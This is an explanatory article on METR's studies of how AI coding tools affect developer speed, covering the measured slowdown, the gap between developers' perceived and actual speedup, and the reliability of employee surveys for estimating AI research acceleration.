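METR has since turned to other methods. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts. Another option is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI. In a pilot of this design, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone had AI, the pilot can't replace a comparison with unaided work.

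METR's other later work concerns research inside Anthropic and does not include an experiment comparing developers with and without AI. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from the growing amount of code merged there that coding agents more than double researchers' output. He assumed the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on internal evidence that METR staff examined, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

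### What the later results suggest about the causes

The late-2025 results seem at first to count against one of METR's five factors, the size and maturity of the repositories. METR drew its new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If large, mature repositories make AI less useful, these recruits should have gained more than the returning developers. They appear to have gained less, with a gain of 4% compared with 18% for the returning developers.

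METR does not make this comparison, and the figures are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so the difference has to be tested directly, using its own standard error. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, the standard errors on the logarithmic scale are about 0.14 for the returning developers and 0.06 for the new recruits. The difference between the groups is about 0.16, with a standard error of about the same size. Even if AI helped both groups equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly a third of the time.

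Selection could also have produced the gap between the returning developers and the new recruits. The returning developers had already agreed once to work without AI, and the new recruits may have withheld more of the tasks on which it helps. If so, the new recruits' true speedup could be the larger one. The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of familiarity with a project, because all the developers worked on their own existing projects.

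The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. The effect of AI differed by about 0.37 on the logarithmic scale between the original sixteen developers and the ten who returned, with a standard error of roughly 0.16. This is a rough calculation, since the ten may differ from the six who did not return and the tasks were different. The returning developers presumably still knew their code, so lost familiarity probably doesn't explain the change. If the change is real, better tools are the obvious explanation, which would fit METR's view that unreliable output had slowed developers down. But the developers also had several more months to practise with AI, so the change would also fit Willison's learning-curve explanation.

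## The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they worked

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, both before and after doing the work. For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI, their average forecast implies 76 minutes with AI, their estimate after the trial implies 80, and the measured effect implies 119. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and both groups were less accurate than the developers.

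| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI | Time with AI for a 100-minute issue |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' post hoc estimate | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The perception gap, the difference between the speedup developers believed they had and the measured effect, was 39 percentage points. Their average estimate of the speedup was only four points lower after doing the work than before.

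### How METR collected the estimates

METR asked developers to forecast how long each issue would take with AI, assuming they used it "to the best of your ability". Over all 246 issues, the forecasts average about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it. Becker and colleagues divide the second average by the first to get 0.76, a 24% reduction in forecast time. This method gives long issues more weight than averaging the percentage reductions for each issue would.

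The economists were mainly academics and PhD students, and the machine learning experts came from universities and leading AI companies. METR told them about the design, the repositories and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. They then guessed the ratio of average time without AI to average time with it. METR offered to pay most of them 50 × (1 − (true ratio − guess)²) dollars, or nothing if that was negative. The true ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. An expert who expected AI to shorten the work by 39% would have guessed 1/0.61, or 1.64, and earned about $18. These experts had not worked on the issues themselves, so how the work felt can't explain their mistake.

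The post hoc estimate comes from one exit survey question about how much AI had changed the time developers took to complete their issues. They were to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. Someone who thought AI had cut their time by 20% would enter 1.25. Becker and colleagues gave more weight to developers who had completed more issues. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after each developer's last issue, so some memories had probably faded.

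Estimating how much AI had changed their speed was much harder for developers than timing an issue. They had to remember their AI-allowed issues, imagine doing each one without AI, and combine the differences into one number. They never saw the same issue done both ways. Their reported times closely matched the screen recordings, which suggests that they could tell how long an issue had just taken. They probably misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, or misremembered their issues at the end.

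Developers can also misjudge their overall speed when they combine their impressions of separate issues. Suppose a developer does five issues that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, four of them take 45 minutes each and the fifth takes three hours. The total is six hours instead of five, a slowdown of 20%. But AI helped on four of the five issues, so a developer who thinks of a typical issue will remember a saving of 25%. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the slowdown did not come only from a few very slow issues. When Becker and colleagues sorted the completion times in each condition from shortest to longest, the AI-allowed times were longer at nearly every point.

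### What developers judged well

Developers could tell long issues from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones, where 1 would mean that actual times rose exactly in line with the forecasts. But changing every forecast by the same percentage would not change these correlations, so developers could do well on this measure and still be badly wrong about how AI affected their speed.

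Developers also seem to have known roughly where AI would help more. Becker and colleagues divided the issues into three groups by the speedup developers had forecast. The slowdown shrank as the forecast speedup rose, and there was none in the top group. The groups are small, however, and three groups would fall into this order by chance one time in six. If the pattern is real, developers could have avoided much of the slowdown by using AI only on the issues where they expected it to help most. They would still have gained little, because AI saved roughly no time even on those issues, where they had expected a large saving.

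Their judgement failed on the average effect of AI, where they got even the direction wrong.

### Over-optimism or an easier way to work

Becker and colleagues count this over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown because developers were free not to use AI. A developer who wanted to work fast and knew how AI affected their speed would have used it only where it saved time on average. Some attempts would still have failed, but the successful ones would have made up for the time lost, so AI should not have slowed this developer down overall.

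Developers lose that protection when they overestimate how much time AI saves. In the earlier example of 10-minute attempts, a usable attempt had to save more than about 23 minutes for AI to be worthwhile. A developer who believes it saves 30 minutes will keep using AI, even if it saves only 15 and each attempt loses about 3 minutes on average.

The trial's data offer no easy test of this explanation. Comparing developers' overestimates of AI with their slowdowns would not help, because the overestimates depend on the measured slowdowns. The two would tend to rise together even if developers' beliefs had no influence on how they worked.

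Developers might instead have accepted slower work because it was easier. One told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he "didn't really think about some of the problems". A third noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain why.

However, the fact that 69% of developers kept using Cursor does little to distinguish between the two explanations. Developers who believed AI saved them a fifth of their time would have kept it for that reason alone. They may also have wanted it for other work, such as unfamiliar code, where it may have been faster.

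The post hoc estimates are more informative. Developers who knowingly gave up speed for comfort should have reported that AI slowed them down, but on average the developers in the trial reported that it sped them up. A deliberate trade is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. Ease could still have contributed to their mistake, because work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time. METR had asked developers to rate the effort of each issue from 1 to 5, and those ratings might have shown whether AI made the work easier. But Becker and colleagues discuss this explanation using only the interviews and the Cursor figure.

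The trial does not establish why developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. They may have remembered its successes better than its failures, or held on to what they had expected. The single estimate they gave at the end can't distinguish between these possibilities. Ruben Bloom, one of the participants, wrote that the result surprised him and that he was now less confident in his sense that AI was speeding him up.

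### Why METR trusts this finding more than the slowdown

The perception gap is statistically much clearer than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, which is close to no effect but far from a 20% saving. On the logarithmic scale, the measured effect is 0.174, about two standard errors from zero. The 20% saving that developers estimated afterward is log 0.80, or −0.223, about five standard errors from the measured effect. This comparison ignores the uncertainty in the developers' average estimate, which comes from only 16 answers. But even if AI had made no difference to speed, they would have overestimated the time saved by 20 percentage points.

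METR also expected the misjudgement to apply more widely than the slowdown, which it suspected might not extend to other ways of working or to later models. There is little evidence for this expectation. In 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, because it was confident in the measurement and thought the alternative, "Developers Overestimate Speedup", understated the result. The slowdown was also awkward for METR, whose earlier research had found that AI could complete increasingly long tasks. If METR was overestimating AI, playing down contrary evidence would have misled people. METR expected many people to see only the chart, so it added details such as the developers' experience and the size of the projects to the title and subtitle.

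### Surveys of AI's effect on research

AI companies survey their staff to find out how much AI is speeding up their research. When METR announced the trial's results, it said the perception gap had made it more pessimistic about using simple employee surveys for this purpose. If people can believe they are saving a fifth of their time while losing time, a company's staff could report a speedup that isn't happening.

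METR raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

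Surveys are cheap, however, and can cover far more people than an experiment. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them separately how AI had changed the speed of their work and its value. The two answers can differ greatly, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

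METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, the other 36 hours of work would take the same time without AI, but the website would take 120 hours. The week's tasks would therefore take 156 hours without AI, which makes the speedup 3.9-fold, even if the website was hardly worth having.

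For one question about value, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as the previous month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, while the median for speed was 3 times. For one of the value questions, respondents also gave a median of 1.3 times for March 2025 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

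March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's first trial, and METR notes that the figure for that month matches what the trial's developers had expected. They expected to take 24% less time with AI, which means working about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76). The people who gave the March figure were not the trial's developers and did different work, so the trial doesn't prove them wrong. But the match isn't evidence that they were right, because the trial's developers turned out to be slower with AI.

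METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the estimates. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although many more of its own staff and contacts did. Answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably when they should have been roughly equivalent. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

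METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favours the view that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the perception gap, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though nobody had to do so. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents in a future survey. It also advises AI companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual staff.

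*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. But METR based its main public estimate on benchmark scores, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

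A researcher may write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a model to train, so the difference between 12 and 1.9 is not another perception gap. But benchmark scores can't show how much of the faster progress was due to AI. METR's subjective estimate of AI's share was roughly 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the figure.
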